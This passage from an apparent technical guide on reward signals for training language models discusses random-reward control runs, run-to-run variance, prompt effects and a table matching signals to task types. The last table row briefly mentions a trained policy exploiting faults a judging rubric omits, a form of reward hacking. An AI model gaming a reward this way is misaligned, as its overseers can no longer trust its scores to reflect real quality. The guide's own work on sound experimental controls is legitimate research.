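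Four of the eight random-reward runs at the later checkpoint produced most of that gain and finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve checkpoints from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. Only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

This variation makes single runs unreliable. Suppose a useless step reward behaves like the coin toss at that checkpoint and produces a large gain in half of the runs. Comparing one run that uses the step reward with one control run would then show a large false advantage a quarter of the time. Reporting only the best of several runs is just as misleading, because picking the best run uses the correct answers.

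Mao and colleagues suggest that training can draw out an ability the model already has when the prompt indicates the kind of task. In one test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. How the model improves in these runs is unclear, and it may only be learning to choose its words more reliably.

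The effect also depends on the training prompts. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards improved a Qwen maths model when all the prompts were mathematical, but had little effect or made it worse when the prompts came from general conversations. An OLMo 3 model trained with random rewards on 100 maths prompts fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K. A control run from another paper therefore can't replace one that uses the same model and prompts.

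Shuffled step scores make a better control than coin tosses because they keep the same set of values. If a trainer swaps the scores between attempts at the same task, any remaining gain can't come from judging which attempt was better. If the trainer instead shuffles the scores among the steps of each attempt, the total stays the same but the scores no longer identify the good steps. If the original scores do no better than this second control, they could be replaced with one number per attempt.

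### Matching the signal to the task

The following table gives a starting point for common kinds of task. The last column lists what would justify paying for more.

| Kind of task | Simplest adequate signal | Reason to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Maths or puzzles that the model sometimes solves | Outcome reward with enough attempts per problem | Readers need correct working, and a program can check it |
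| Maths or puzzles that the model never solves | Easier related problems or worked solutions, then an outcome reward | Neither exists, but a program or a well-tested judge can recognise progress |
| Questions with only a few possible answers | Outcome reward plus program checks on the steps | Lucky guesses still pass the checks |
| Formal proofs | The proof assistant's verdict | Most groups fail, so the position of the first error adds information |
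| Competitive programming | All-or-nothing tests | All-fail groups remain common after easier problems and more attempts |
| Long software or terminal tasks | Credit for each requirement, with a bonus for finishing | Episodes are expensive enough to justify scoring intermediate states |
| Writing with explicit constraints | Program checks plus a compulsory judged item for the request itself | Answers meet the items but read badly |
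| Open-ended answers | A judge with a specific rubric, including items for errors | The policy finds faults that the rubric omits |
| Any task on which a stronger model is available as a teacher | On-policy distillation | The student has to surpass the teacher, which calls for an outcome reward |
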